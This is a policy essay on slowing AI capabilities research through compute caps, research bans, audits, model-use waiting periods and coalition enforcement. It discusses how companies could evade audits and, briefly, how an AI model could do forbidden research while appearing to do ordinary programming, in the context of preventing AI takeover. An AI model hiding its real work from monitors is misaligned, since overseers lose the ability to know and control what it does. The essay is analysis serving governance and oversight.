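The cap applies to a share of the company's compute, so the permitted amount grows as total compute grows. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If total compute grows about fourfold a year, the 15% share a year later is almost as much compute as the original 64%, which is consistent with the estimated delay of one year. A longer delay would require a percentage cap that kept falling, or a limit set as a fixed amount of compute. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments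 to use that time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

Barnett's findings suggest that the effect on algorithms alone could be modest. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would still have 150,000 for research, far more than the cited innovations needed. But it couldn't run as many experiments, including the failed ones that Barnett was unable to count. The 15% would also have to cover training more capable models, which would leave fewer chips for experiments.

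Enforcement would begin with a log of every job on the company's chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with what code or model. The company would convert usage on different chips to a common unit and classify each job, partly by hand and partly with AI. It would then publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. The report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company didn't count as capabilities research.

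A company could cheat by renting unreported chips or by misclassifying its work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) call the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

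An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggested reserving minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the results to its competitors. But any efficiency improvements still made with the safety share would become public, and small developers could use them too.

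Lifland and colleagues would adjust the shares based on AI capabilities, as measured by an index such as ECI. A government could set a 15% cap without testing any model, but it would need such measurements to tell whether the cap was slowing progress enough.

### Free research and the definition of banned work

MIRI itself says that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Its proposed ban would restrict more ordinary scientific work than a compute cap would. It covers publishing and teaching as well as experiments, so a mathematician could violate it without using an AI chip.

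American law has precedents for such a ban, but they don't settle whether it would be constitutional. Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons has been secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in the private sector. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. The government also used arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996, and it can still order inventors to keep patent applications secret.

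Scientists sometimes accept limits voluntarily. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms that ruled out the most dangerous experiments. They could name those experiments precisely, such as cloning toxin genes. AI researchers would struggle to name what to rule out, because a general improvement in training often looks like routine engineering. FlashAttention, for example, makes both medical and general-purpose models cheaper to train.

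The wording of Article VIII leaves many such cases to officials. One improvement of 5% probably isn't "significant", but fifteen of them together roughly double efficiency if their effects multiply. If officials read the word strictly, they would stop much harmless work, but a loose reading would let steady progress continue. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that they can't define capabilities research precisely either. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so a company would have to fit some valuable safety research into its 15%.

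A compute budget is easier to defend on grounds of research freedom, because scientists can still study, discuss and publish whatever they like. It also does less damage when officials misjudge a project, since the project uses up part of the budget but remains legal. But because it restricts only compute, it can't stop a brilliant idea that needs few chips.

### Secret work and AI researchers

Large secret projects would involve many people and chips, so Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice them. They are less confident that the agencies would notice a few researchers developing an alternative to deep learning on ordinary hardware. The agencies would also pass reports of accidental discoveries to the Research Controls division, which would then hold a collection of the methods it was trying to suppress, and a leak could undo years of restraint.

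Almost any of these rules would require compute audits. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around nearly every restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Even a rule about when staff may start using a new model depends on knowing what all the chips are doing.

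Tracking human researchers is much less useful when AI systems also do research. When Scher and colleagues wrote MIRI's draft in 2025, it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up AI development substantially. METR now tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a data centre is training a new model, but it is harder to check whether an existing model is inventing a better algorithm while appearing to do ordinary programming. Enforcing the draft would therefore require close monitoring of how people use models, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

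Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* says that AI systems that fully automated AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. The chips could run only so many experiments at once, and training each generation would take months, but Forethought sees plausible ways around both obstacles. If progress were that fast, a cap on training runs could lose its effect very quickly.

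One advantage of a limit on research compute is that it also restricts research done by AI systems, which need chips to think as well as to run experiments. Larsen and Dean count both uses towards the 15%. A company could still get more research from the same chips as its models improved, so the cap would weaken over time.

Governments could also require companies to wait before using their newest models for AI research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and its chief executive proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months. Two weeks mainly leaves time for testing, while nine months would force a company to do this research with models well behind its best.

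### Countries outside the agreement

Research restrictions are especially vulnerable to countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. Their draft agreement would deny AI chips to countries outside the coalition, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt dangerous projects. But Barnett infers that chip export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because the hardware they already have is probably enough.

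A slowdown in the leading countries would still affect the others. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Countries with few researchers would also lose a major source of ideas if the leading companies and universities stopped publishing.

These effects would delay outsiders but not control them. If a laboratory outside the agreement published a method ten times as efficient, anyone with a small hidden cluster could use it, even if every member had obeyed the ban. A government that restricts research therefore still has to regularly measure the efficiency of the best methods known anywhere in the world, and lower its compute limit if they improve.
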